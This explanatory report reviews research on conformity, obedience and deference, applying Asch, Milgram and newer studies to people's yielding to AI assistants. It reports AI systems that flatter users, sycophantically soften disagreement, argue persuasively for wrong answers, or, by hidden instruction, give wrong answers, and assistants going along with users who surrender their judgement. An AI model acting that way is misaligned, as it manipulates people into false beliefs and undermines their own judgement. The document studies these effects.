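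Further research has found the same gap between prediction and behaviour. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports that 27% of people who imagined the request said they would allow the search, while 92% of those who faced it agreed. The gap also appeared with handbags and backpacks, in a more representative sample, and when people could earn money by predicting accurately.

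These are unusually clear cases of outward compliance, although they involve complying with a request rather than agreeing with a claim. The person asking was also a researcher with some authority in the laboratory, so awkwardness may not fully explain the compliance. But anyone who reads Ruth's chat is in much the same position as the people who imagined the request. Readers see three polite objections and may wrongly assume that she could easily have said no again. If pressure from an assistant works in the same way, adding "feel free to disagree" to each message may not help much.

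### When the speaker is a machine

Some of this pressure should disappear with an assistant. Ruth can't hurt its feelings or snub it by closing the laptop mid-conversation, and she has no friendship with it to protect. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, people who talked with a single AI agent hardly ever reported pressure to agree.

But people don't necessarily drop their social habits when they know they are talking to software. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which flattery from a computer had effects similar to flattery from a person. If Ruth says "please" to the assistant, she may also feel rude refusing it.

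An objection from an assistant still calls for a reply, which takes work, and an assistant can produce objections faster than a person can. Ruth also still has a practical reason to correct the assistant, because it might act on a mistaken idea of what she wants. Voice assistants add time pressure. Speakers usually leave gaps of only 200 to 300 milliseconds between turns, which isn't long enough to plan even a simple sentence from scratch.

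The experiments by Jones and colleagues are evidence that the wish not to offend is not the main reason people yield in conversation. If it were, people should yield less to a chatbot than to another person, but the results suggest the opposite.

### Four experiments with an adviser that argues

In each experiment, people answered 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics and probability and rated their confidence. They then reconsidered five of the questions, usually after discussing each with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question.

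The chatbot was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, both much older than the best models of late 2026. The table shows how often people ended up choosing the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Fifth question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | One the person was unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
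| 2: chatbot | No | One the person was unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | The person's most confident correct answer | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | The person's most confident correct answer | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | One the person was confident about, rightly or wrongly | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human | Yes | One the person was confident about, rightly or wrongly | 51% | 45% | not tested |

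Some people would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance falls from one half for someone with no idea to zero for someone completely certain. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row therefore raised the rate of switching only about 21 percentage points above chance.

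In the third experiment, the baseline was about 3% because people began almost certain of their answers. Without feedback, 48% of them still gave up a correct answer after talking with an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier question. The rate for the adviser with a perfect record was 38%, which was not significantly different. People who saw the correct answers could tell the two advisers apart and followed the unreliable one only 21% of the time, a rate no longer clearly above chance.

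The third experiment was also the one in which a conversation moved far more people than a single line naming the answer did (42% versus 17%).

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants, recruited online and told to argue for a given answer. Across all five questions, including those on which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. The gap was already present on the first question, before either adviser had a track record.

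Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked with the chatbot correctly identified it, but about half of those who had talked with a person thought it was an AI. Among those who had talked with a person, the ones who thought it was an AI gave way about as often as the ones who thought it was a person. This is hard to explain if people give way mainly to spare a person's feelings.

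The chatbot may simply have argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and arrived at about the same intervals. It also used far more mathematics. Human advisers sometimes undermined a correct answer with invented claims, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

### Politeness or belief

In the third experiment, people's confidence also shifted towards the chatbot's wrong answer, by an average of 39 percentage points after a conversation and 20 points after the single line. People who agreed only to be polite would have little reason to feel sure of their new answer.

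In the first experiment, 79% of participants took the chatbot's answer to the fifth question, and average confidence across all participants rose from 21% to 76%. Even if everyone who kept their own answer was completely certain, those who switched must have averaged at least about 70% confidence in their new answer. Participants entered these answers on a form after the conversation ended, when they no longer had to face the chatbot.

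Participants also responded to the quality of the argument, at least when they had started out confident. In the third experiment, among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions, the chatbot persuaded 81% when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. The single line was no more persuasive when it was true. Politeness or blind deference alone would not explain why the chatbot was more persuasive when it was right.

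Awkwardness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between 17% and 42%. Most people who changed their answers seem to have come to believe the new ones, through argument, trust in the adviser, or both. But participants reported their confidence to researchers, and a person who has just changed her answer may want to appear consistent. Jones and colleagues also measured belief only straight after the conversation and didn't pay participants for accuracy. Participants had little at stake in questions about physics, while Ruth has worked at the hospital for years and knows what she wants from her evenings.

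The experiments also don't show that people gave way because a conversation was long. In the first experiment, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes and contained about six messages. Longer conversations were no more persuasive, and in the second experiment they were slightly less so. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, but those who rated themselves more expert in the subject did not. This fits the idea that answering a fluent argument takes effort, which some people are less willing to make.

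### Flattery and agreeableness

Conversational pressure might still have had some effect through flattery, since it is harder to contradict someone who has just praised you. Jones and colleagues had another AI model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the chatbot flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds that the participant would come to agree were about 1.5 times as high, and about 1.8 times as high after the researchers adjusted for other tactics. Appeals to authority were associated with failure to persuade, but that link disappeared after the same adjustment.

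The chatbot might have flattered people because they were already wavering. To help rule this out, the researchers looked only at the chatbot's opening message and controlled for what the participant had just written. Flattery in that message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of agreement. This is suggestive, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and praise may work by making people like or trust an adviser rather than by making it awkward to disagree.

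Frantzi and colleagues found no such link for a broader kind of agreeableness. They studied 616 people in the UK, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers either instructed the AI to hold one of those positions or assigned it none. A control group recorded their views without talking to the AI. Everyone rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

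Compared with the control group, people who talked with an AI that took the "not far enough" side moved 0.96 points towards that view, and those who talked with one that took the "too far" side moved 0.38 points towards that one. The AI with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

The researchers then looked for social sycophancy, in which the AI reinforced the user's opinion and avoided seriously challenging it, sometimes by softening its disagreement until little was left. They found it in 98% of the conversations where the AI had no assigned position and in 87% of the others. This sycophancy was not associated with opinion change. The estimated difference was 0.05 points, well within the margin of error.

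That result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only about one conversation in eleven lacked sycophancy, so there were few to compare the rest with. The margin of error allows for an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the effect of the AI arguing "too far". The study also seems to have measured people's positions on the scale, not how far they moved towards the AI's side, so if sycophancy had helped the AI to win people over to both positions, the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

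The two findings are therefore compatible. Flattery is narrower than sycophancy, and many of the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied contained none, so they could compare conversations with and without it. A sycophantic AI may also have offset any gain in goodwill by arguing less forcefully.

People who talked with a sycophantic AI felt more aligned with it, felt more positive about the conversation, and rated the AI as more persuasive, even though their opinions had not measurably moved any further. Asking users whether an assistant convinced them may therefore partly measure how agreeable they found it.

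## Conformity to the answers of people and machines

When an adviser argues, it is hard to separate the force of the reasons from the discomfort of being contradicted. In Solomon Asch's line experiments of the 1950s, the people who contradicted the participant gave no reasons, and he could see for himself that they were wrong.

### The line experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and compared lines. One card showed a single vertical line. Another showed three, one of which was the same length, and the students took turns calling out the number of the matching line. All but one of the students were working for Asch. On 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all named the same wrong line, which was off by at least three quarters of an inch. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly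 everyone else answer before he spoke.

People who judge the lines in Asch's experiment on their own make mistakes less than 1% of the time. His 123 participants yielded to the majority in 36.8% of their answers on the 12 rounds in which the majority was wrong. About a quarter of them never yielded, and a few yielded nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies, objects that people usually retell this as a story about conformity, although about two thirds of the answers were independent.

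Participants gave wrong answers 3.6% of the time when they faced one opponent, 13.6% with two, and 31.8% with three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little difference.

Participants made a quarter as many errors when one other person gave the right answers. Errors also fell, to 9%, when this ally named a line that was even more wrong than the majority's. When the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, participants' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he left for an appointment with the dean instead.

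*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) also reports a variation in which 14 participants wrote their answers while everyone else still spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual figure, which suggests that much of the yielding was outward compliance. But the group was small, and nearly all of them assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so they weren't answering in private. Anonymity reduced errors far less in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on others hearing the answer.

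Asch also checked whether people gave way as the disagreement went on. He put 19 participants through 36 critical rounds, using two sets of lines, each shown 18 times. They made an average of 4.05 errors in the first 12 rounds, 4.68 in the next 12 and 4.78 in the last 12, differences that were not significant. Nobody who held out for the first eight rounds yielded later. Repeated contradiction did not noticeably wear these participants down, although Asch would not predict the effect of a much longer session.

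### What participants said afterwards

In interviews afterward, Asch found that people had given the same wrong answers for different reasons, and he sorted them into three groups. A very few insisted that they had always named the line that looked right to them. Others saw the lines correctly but decided that the majority must know better. One of these, who yielded ten times, was poorly coordinated and had come to expect to do badly on physical tests. A third group knew that the majority was wrong but went along because they couldn't bear to stand out.

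In this report's terms, participants who thought the majority knew better deferred, and those who wanted to blend in acquiesced. Many had mixed motives. One trusted his eyes but also thought seven people had to be right, and he didn't want to be the only one disagreeing. Another sounds like Ruth when she was tired: "After disagreeing for so long, you figure you might as well agree."

Some participants, by contrast, came to believe that the majority was right but kept naming the line they saw, because they thought that was their job. Refusing to agree can therefore misrepresent a person's beliefs as much as agreeing can.

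Asch's team also asked 58 participants whether they had ever given the others' answer against their own first choice, and how often. Those who had never yielded were almost completely accurate. Nearly all the rest gave too low a number, and some who had yielded ten or twelve times reported only one or two. Asch thought that most of them didn't want to admit it. If users of AI systems are similar, surveys that ask them whether they felt pressure to agree, like the one by Song and colleagues, will miss some of that pressure.

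### A recent replication

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern with five accomplices per group and 202 valid participants of both sexes. On the six critical rounds, participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. This is similar to Asch's figure, though Franzen and Mader cite an earlier review of 44 close replications that found an average of 25%.

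Half of the participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. The payment gave them no information about the length of the lines, but it could have made them look more carefully or made them more willing to say what they already saw. Franzen and Mader also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which payment halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a hard one. This pattern is consistent with people going along to fit in when they know the answer and deferring to others when they don't. However, the experiment had only 90 participants, and other studies of payment have produced conflicting results.

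The Bern students then answered five political questions aloud, again after hearing most of the group. Asked whether Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said yes when the accomplices had said yes, compared with 29% when the accomplices had said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Assuming that nobody set out to contradict the group, about 38% of people would have given whichever answer they heard.

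The questions were broad, and many students may have had no settled view to give up. Franzen and Mader didn't ask the questions again in private, so nobody knows how many students believed the answers they had given.

### When the majority is made of robots

Researchers have used robots in place of Asch's accomplices, with mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) summarises two of these studies. Brandstetter and colleagues recreated the experiment and found no significant conformity to the robots, but Salomons and colleagues did find conformity using a different version of the task.

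*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) compared robots with people. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults did the task alone, with three human peers, or with three small humanoid robots, and the peers all gave the same wrong answer on two of every three tests. The adults often followed the people but resisted the robots. When the researchers repeated the study with children aged seven to nine, the children conformed to the robots.

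The adults' resistance makes sense. They could see the lines clearly, so they didn't need the robots' answers, and they had little social reason to agree with three robots. But with only 60 adults in three groups, the study could have missed a weak effect. People would probably also give a machine's answer more weight when they can't check it by looking.

### Three bots on a quiz show

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) reports a 2022 experiment in which 72 students at Heidelberg University answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on six economic policy statements, then answered everything again after seeing the answers of three bots. The instructions said plainly that these were bots, but each had a nickname and a computer-generated face. The bots were simple scripts that gave no arguments. They agreed with one another on 20 of the 23 factual questions and on all the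 policy statements.

The study measures factual conformity as one percentage minus another. The first is how often a student switched to the bots' answer when her first answer differed from theirs. The second is how often she switched away when her first answer matched theirs. For example, if a student first disagreed with the bots on 12 questions and switched to their answer on 9, the first percentage is 75%. If she first matched them on 8 questions and switched away on one, the second is 12.5%, and her score is 62.5%. The average score was 63.4%.

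On the policy statements, students moved an average of 22.9% of the way from their initial answers towards the bots' answers. For example, a student whose answers initially averaged 4 on a five-point scale would have moved 25% of the way if the bots' answers averaged 2 and hers ended at 3.5.

The study had no group that took the quiz twice without bots, so it can't show how many answers would have changed anyway. Students may have remembered the right answer when they saw a question again, or tried harder because accuracy in the second round determined most of their earnings. If the bots were right about that question, the improvement would count as conformity. The paper doesn't report how many of the bots' answers were wrong. Random guessing is a smaller concern because it would produce a negative score. With five options, someone who guessed blindly both times would switch to the bots'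 answer on a fifth of the questions where they first disagreed with the bots and away from it on four fifths of those where they first agreed, which gives a score of minus 60%.

The second round, in which students saw three bots' answers, also cut the time per question from 20 seconds to 10, so they had less time to search their memories. Following the bots could be sensible. The experimenters had told students that the bots decided about as well as average people, and if three average people agree on a fact such as the location of the Cape of Good Hope, their answer is probably worth taking seriously. Students who had done worse in the first round followed the bots more, as one would expect if they were borrowing knowledge.

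For these reasons, the 63.4% figure doesn't show that people conform more to bots than Asch's participants did to people. Asch measured how often people gave up an answer they could see was right, while many of the Heidelberg students may have had no idea what the answer was.

The movement on policy is smaller but harder to explain as borrowed knowledge, since the statements had no correct answers. It might partly reflect drift towards the middle of the scale when students answered a second time. Such drift would move students towards the bots in the half of the design where the bots took the other side of the issue, but away from them in the half where the bots took a more extreme position on the student's own side. The study found no significant difference between the two halves, although with 72 students it could have missed a modest one.

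*Social Conformity to Bots* attributes the policy result mainly to normative influence, the discomfort of being the only one who disagrees. That is possible, but the students may not have kept the label "bot" in mind. When the experimenters later asked them to describe the others in their group, 65 of the 72 didn't call them bots, and some described their personalities or politics. Perhaps they had forgotten or were playing along. Either way, the result may apply more to faces with nicknames than to software that people think of as software.

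### An agent that lets itself be persuaded

Sasaki and Inaba asked whether people would follow an AI agent that changed its position in front of them. They recruited 480 people in Japan for a text conversation in which an agent running on GPT-4.1 urged them to eat more healthily. Most participants were joined by a second agent, Yuu, which the first agent also tried to persuade. Yuu raised doubts for two turns, then on the third either accepted the advice or kept raising doubts until the end.

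Participants were in four groups of 120. Two groups first chatted with Yuu for five turns; Yuu later gave in with one group but did not with the other. The third group saw Yuu give in without having chatted with it, and the fourth had no Yuu. Before the conversation, everyone rated their eating habits on a scale from 1 to 5, and afterward they rated how they would like to eat on the same scale.

People who had chatted with Yuu and then saw it give in shifted 0.625 points more than those who saw it hold out, but not significantly more than people who had talked with the persuader alone. Without the earlier chat, people who saw Yuu give in shifted about 0.16 points less on average than those with the persuader alone, though this difference wasn't significant either. Seeing Yuu hold out had a clearer effect, reducing the shift by 0.358 points compared with the persuader alone. When it held out,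 Yuu seems to have acted much like Asch's ally, making it easier for people to stay unconvinced.

After the conversation, participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. Their acceptance jumped at the third turn, when Yuu gave in. Sasaki and Inaba see this as a direct response to Yuu's change of mind. However, these participants had started out less accepting than participants in conversations without Yuu, so part of the jump may have been a recovery from the doubts Yuu had raised. Before the conversation, they had also practised judging whether Yuu's replies showed persuasion, so they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

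### One assistant, or several that agree

Asch's participants hardly ever yielded to a single opponent, yet the AI assistant in the experiment by Jones and colleagues talked many students out of answers they had been almost sure of. Asch's lone opponent gave no reasons and knew no more about the lines than the participant did, whereas an assistant can argue and can seem better informed. Its influence over one user therefore has little to do with being outnumbered, so Asch's error rates are a poor guide to how strong that influence is. His interviews are more useful, because Ruth can defer to one assistant, or go along with it against her own judgement, just as his participants did with a group.

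That changes if the assistant consults two other agents and tells her that all three recommend the promotion. Most of the effect in Asch's experiment came from increasing the number of opponents from one to three. Song and colleagues likewise found that people reported more pressure from five agents than from one. People may also discount a machine's views less when machines are common. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds. People were less willing to adopt something from a partner they took to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened in groups with a large share of agents.

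Whether Ruth *should* be more impressed by three agents depends on how independent they are. Suppose each is right 80% of the time about questions with two equally likely answers. If they make their mistakes independently, a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, the same as one agent's answer.

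Agents that see one another's answers may also copy them. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 openly available language models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. On average, the models dropped their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time, and 16.7% when the peers belonged to the same group as the model. One correct peer from that group made almost no difference, whereas one ally in Asch's experiment removed most of the pressure. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the average rate from 13.3% to 6.7%.

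Knowing this might not help Ruth much. Many of Asch's participants yielded even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker.

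## Obedience and deference to machine authority

People yield to authority as well as to majorities. A user may obey an AI system because she thinks it is entitled to direct her, or defer to it because she thinks it knows better. Researchers have studied these two kinds of authority in very different ways.

### Milgram's shock experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience in the early 1960s. A volunteer acting as a teacher tested a learner and pressed a switch to give him what the volunteer believed was an electric shock for each mistake, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. When the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

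The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that in one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants went to the highest switch, two steps beyond a label warning of severe shock. Results varied widely between versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum of 450 volts. The rate depended partly on how directive, legitimate, consistent and physically distant the experimenter was, and on how closely the participant, acting as teacher, was connected to the learner.

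Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2009. To limit participants' distress, he stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point at which the learner first demands to leave. 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% at the same point in the version he copied. Polish researchers use the same limit. In the standard condition of *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts, but it is unknown how many of them would have continued to 450.

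Milgram thought that people under authority stop seeing themselves as responsible and act as instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam think instead that participants identified with science, saw the experimenter as its representative, and went along because they believed in the work.

One argument for their view is that in Burger's replication, nobody continued after the fourth prompt, the only one that is plainly an order. If people were simply obeying, an order should have worked best. But only people who had already balked at three prompts heard the fourth, so they were the hardest to persuade. Critics also object that participants' accounts of their own behaviour don't sound like those of willing followers.

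Grzyb and Dolinski found partial support for the idea that people obey less if they teach the learner the material before testing him. Perhaps teaching him puts them partly on his side, as Reicher and Haslam would expect, or it may just make his pain harder to ignore.

Milgram's account of obedience implies that people might obey an AI system merely because it seems to be in charge, whereas Reicher and Haslam's implies that they will follow it only as far as they share the purpose it serves. On the latter view, a hospital worker who cares about the patients might follow the hospital's safety software without complaint, but ignore it when it tells her how to decorate her desk.

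### A robot in the experimenter's place

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a humanoid robot give the commands, while a control group took commands from a person. Participants again had ten switches and a limit of 150 volts. Science in Poland, a news service, reported that people will do harm when a robot tells them to.

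However, university researchers recruited the participants and set up the experiment, and a participant could reasonably have assumed that the researchers were responsible for whatever the robot asked. People will evidently take orders relayed by a machine, but it is much less clear whether they would take the same orders from a machine without an institution's backing.

### A pointless rule chosen by ChatGPT

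Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested obedience with no robot, no victim and no apparent purpose. They recruited 977 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until they pressed a stop button, and they kept whatever was left.

A rule also required participants to press the button only after a sign on the screen changed from minus to plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Breaking it harmed nobody and carried no penalty. The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and told 490 that another Prolific user had. Before starting, everyone had to answer a question about who had chosen it.

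When ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% of people followed it, compared with 63.9% when a person had chosen it. The true difference could be slightly larger, but a further test indicated that it was less than 6.7 percentage points. Following the rule also cost people less than it appears to. Each person's bonus came from one of four tasks, picked at random, so if all four were equally likely, the average cost was about 30 cents.

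Participants followed the rule no less when ChatGPT set it, although they did notice the difference between the two rule-setters. On a scale from 1 to 11, they felt less close to ChatGPT (3.9) than to other Prolific users (5.7). They were also less inclined to say that ChatGPT's rule felt like it came from a real person.

The participants were probably not obeying ChatGPT, because they never interacted with it. The researchers told them in the instructions, "There is a rule for this," said who had chosen it, and reminded them of it just before the coins appeared. A participant who thought she should do what the researchers asked would have behaved the same way in both groups.

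Other results also suggest that ChatGPT's authority does not explain why people followed its rule. In an earlier experiment with the same coins, 58% of people followed a rule from the experimenters themselves. A related study by Suri and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the rule came from the experimenter, a stranger, a political ally or a political opponent. Among people who got ChatGPT's rule, neither their attitude to AI nor their trust in it predicted whether they followed the rule. If ChatGPT's authority had been the reason, people who thought well of AI should have been more likely to follow it.

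Suri and colleagues give authority almost no role in their explanation of why people follow rules. They think people do so partly out of respect for rules and partly because they believe others follow them or would disapprove of anyone who didn't. After the task, they asked participants whether they would follow the rule at each of five levels of disapproval from others. In the ChatGPT group, 35% said they would follow it whatever others thought, 18% said they would never follow it, and 36% were more willing to follow it as disapproval grew.

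The experiment had no condition in which a roll of dice chose the rule, and adding one would help settle the matter. If 64% of people obeyed that rule too, ChatGPT's name made no difference. It would also help to see whether people obey a rule that ChatGPT itself gives them in a conversation outside a research study.

Even so, the result matters for AI assistants used at work. If Ruth's hospital software shows an instruction to enter every refill twice, she will probably follow it whether it came from a manager or a language model. The software can have this effect without any authority of its own, as long as the hospital presents the output as its rules.

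### Wrong answers people asked for

Authority based on knowledge influences what people believe. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but still judges the result.

They tested this with seven questions that tempt people into a wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

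In the first study, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

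The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and those who worked alone got 54% of the questions wrong. Some people who appeared to follow the assistant would therefore have made the same mistake without it.

Accuracy is a better guide. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, about 14 points below people who worked alone. But they consulted it in only 53% of cases. If the assistant had no effect when people didn't consult it, the whole drop came from the cases in which they did, where it amounts to a large effect of about 27 points.

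Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Confidence didn't fall noticeably among those who happened to get more wrong answers from it. In a later study that asked about confidence after each question, people were just as sure when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. They seem to have believed what they wrote, so outward compliance is an unlikely explanation.

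Participants who accepted the answers weren't necessarily deferring to the AI. Each answer came with an explanation, which some participants may have read and found convincing. Others may have accepted the answer because they wanted to finish. Shaw and Nave count all of these people as having surrendered.

### Time limits, money and trust

Shaw and Nave ran two more studies, with 485 and 450 people. In one, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the other, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often people adopted the assistant's answer after consulting it.

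| Study and condition | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit, payment or feedback | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit didn't make people noticeably more likely to follow a wrong answer. It did lower their accuracy, with or without help, and fewer of those who rejected a wrong answer found the right one. Running out of time counted as a mistake, so some of them may just have been too slow.

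With both payment and feedback, people rejected wrong answers more than twice as often (42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them) and followed right answers slightly more often. They must have been checking the answers, since general suspicion of the assistant would have led them to reject more right answers too. Because payment and feedback were given together, the study can't show which mattered. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues earned nothing for accuracy, yet those who saw the correct answers were much less likely to follow an adviser that was always wrong, so feedback alone may have a large effect.

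Shaw and Nave then pooled their data from 1,372 people. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and got the question right in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the question wrong in 7.1%.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. But participants filled out the trust questionnaire after the task, so some may have said they trusted AI because they had just spent ten minutes relying on it.

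Scott-Sharoni found that people followed less humanlike agents more. This may be because people expect a machine to be good with facts but begin to suspect ordinary human error when it chats like a friend. Politeness is less likely to be the main reason, since people have less reason to be polite to something that seems less like a person.

Shaw and Nave's participants were not necessarily foolish to rely on the assistant, since they had no way of knowing it was rigged to be wrong half the time. Even so, it helped them slightly on average. Assuming it was right and wrong equally often, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, against 46% for those who worked alone. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best thing to do. If the participants made a mistake, it was becoming much more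 confident when their accuracy had improved only slightly.

### Users who call the assistant "Master"

Outside the laboratory, users rarely say why they accept an answer, but some openly put the assistant above themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They were interested in conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values.

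To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. One model screened out conversations that posed almost no such risk, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on several scales, each running from none to severe. The scale for "authority projection" measured how far a user treated the assistant as an authority:

- Mild: the user occasionally treats it as an authority on some subject, for example by calling it the expert.
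- Moderate: the user regularly puts its judgement above her own, for example by telling it that it knows better than she does.
- Severe: the user treats it as a sovereign or divine authority and submits to it completely.

This scale does not separate the two kinds of authority. A user who calls the assistant an expert credits it with knowledge, but one who submits to it seems to give it a right to command. In one group of severe cases, users called the assistant "Master", described themselves as its servants and asked its permission for routine decisions. Someone could do that without believing the assistant knew much, just as someone could trust it entirely on tax law without asking its permission for anything.

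Open submission is rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe authority projection appeared in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, or nearly 400 of the 1.5 million, and mild cases in about 1 in 175. At the severe rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 26,000 severe cases daily.

Even these figures should be treated with caution. When the researchers examined 539 moderate and severe cases more closely, the most common pattern was a user treating the assistant as an expert or mentor. In the next most common, the user was the master and made the assistant play the servant, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some severe cases involved role play, and others were little more than the phrase "Problem solved, my master" in computer code. Moderate cases were also rarer than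 severe ones, which is odd for a scale of this kind and may also indicate a problem with the ratings.

When the researchers checked the ratings against human judgements, over 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a "moderate" as agreeing with a "severe". The screening step also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. All the data came from one company's assistant, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they usually couldn't tell what a user did afterwards.

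These figures also miss some deference. A user who accepts everything the assistant tells her but never remarks on its wisdom would count as "none". The participants in Shaw and Nave's studies who copied a wrong answer and moved on would probably not have shown up in them either.

Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk, those with more authority projection more often contained signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written for them. This association may not be causal, because people in a crisis may both look for someone to tell them what to do and make decisions they regret.

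Users asked what they should do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to text back, and mostly accepted the answer without argument, so hardly any of this was capitulation. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their own judgement, with Claude going along with it. Ruth's situation is nearly the opposite, since she had a view and the assistant kept arguing against it.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions also received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but the researchers identified those cases partly by signs of regret, so low ratings were expected. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false and acted on it. A high rating therefore doesn't rule out that the user deferred unwisely.

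### What to check before deferring

Sharma and colleagues regard deference as a problem only when it leaves someone with false beliefs or leads her away from her own values. This standard is sensible but hard to apply in advance. A user who could already tell that a belief was false wouldn't need to defer, so she needs something else she can check beforehand.

The assistant's record on the same kind of question is the most useful thing to check. Suppose Ruth uses an assistant at work to calculate doses, compares its first 30 answers with a reference book, and finds them all correct. This is encouraging, but an assistant that is wrong one time in ten would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time. To be equally sure that it errs less than one time in a hundred, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row. The number of checks she needs depends on how much a mistake would harm a patient.

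The checks also have to resemble the cases in which she will rely on the assistant. She learns little about its doses for premature babies by checking thirty routine prescriptions for adults. If the company replaces the model behind the assistant, her earlier checks may no longer apply.

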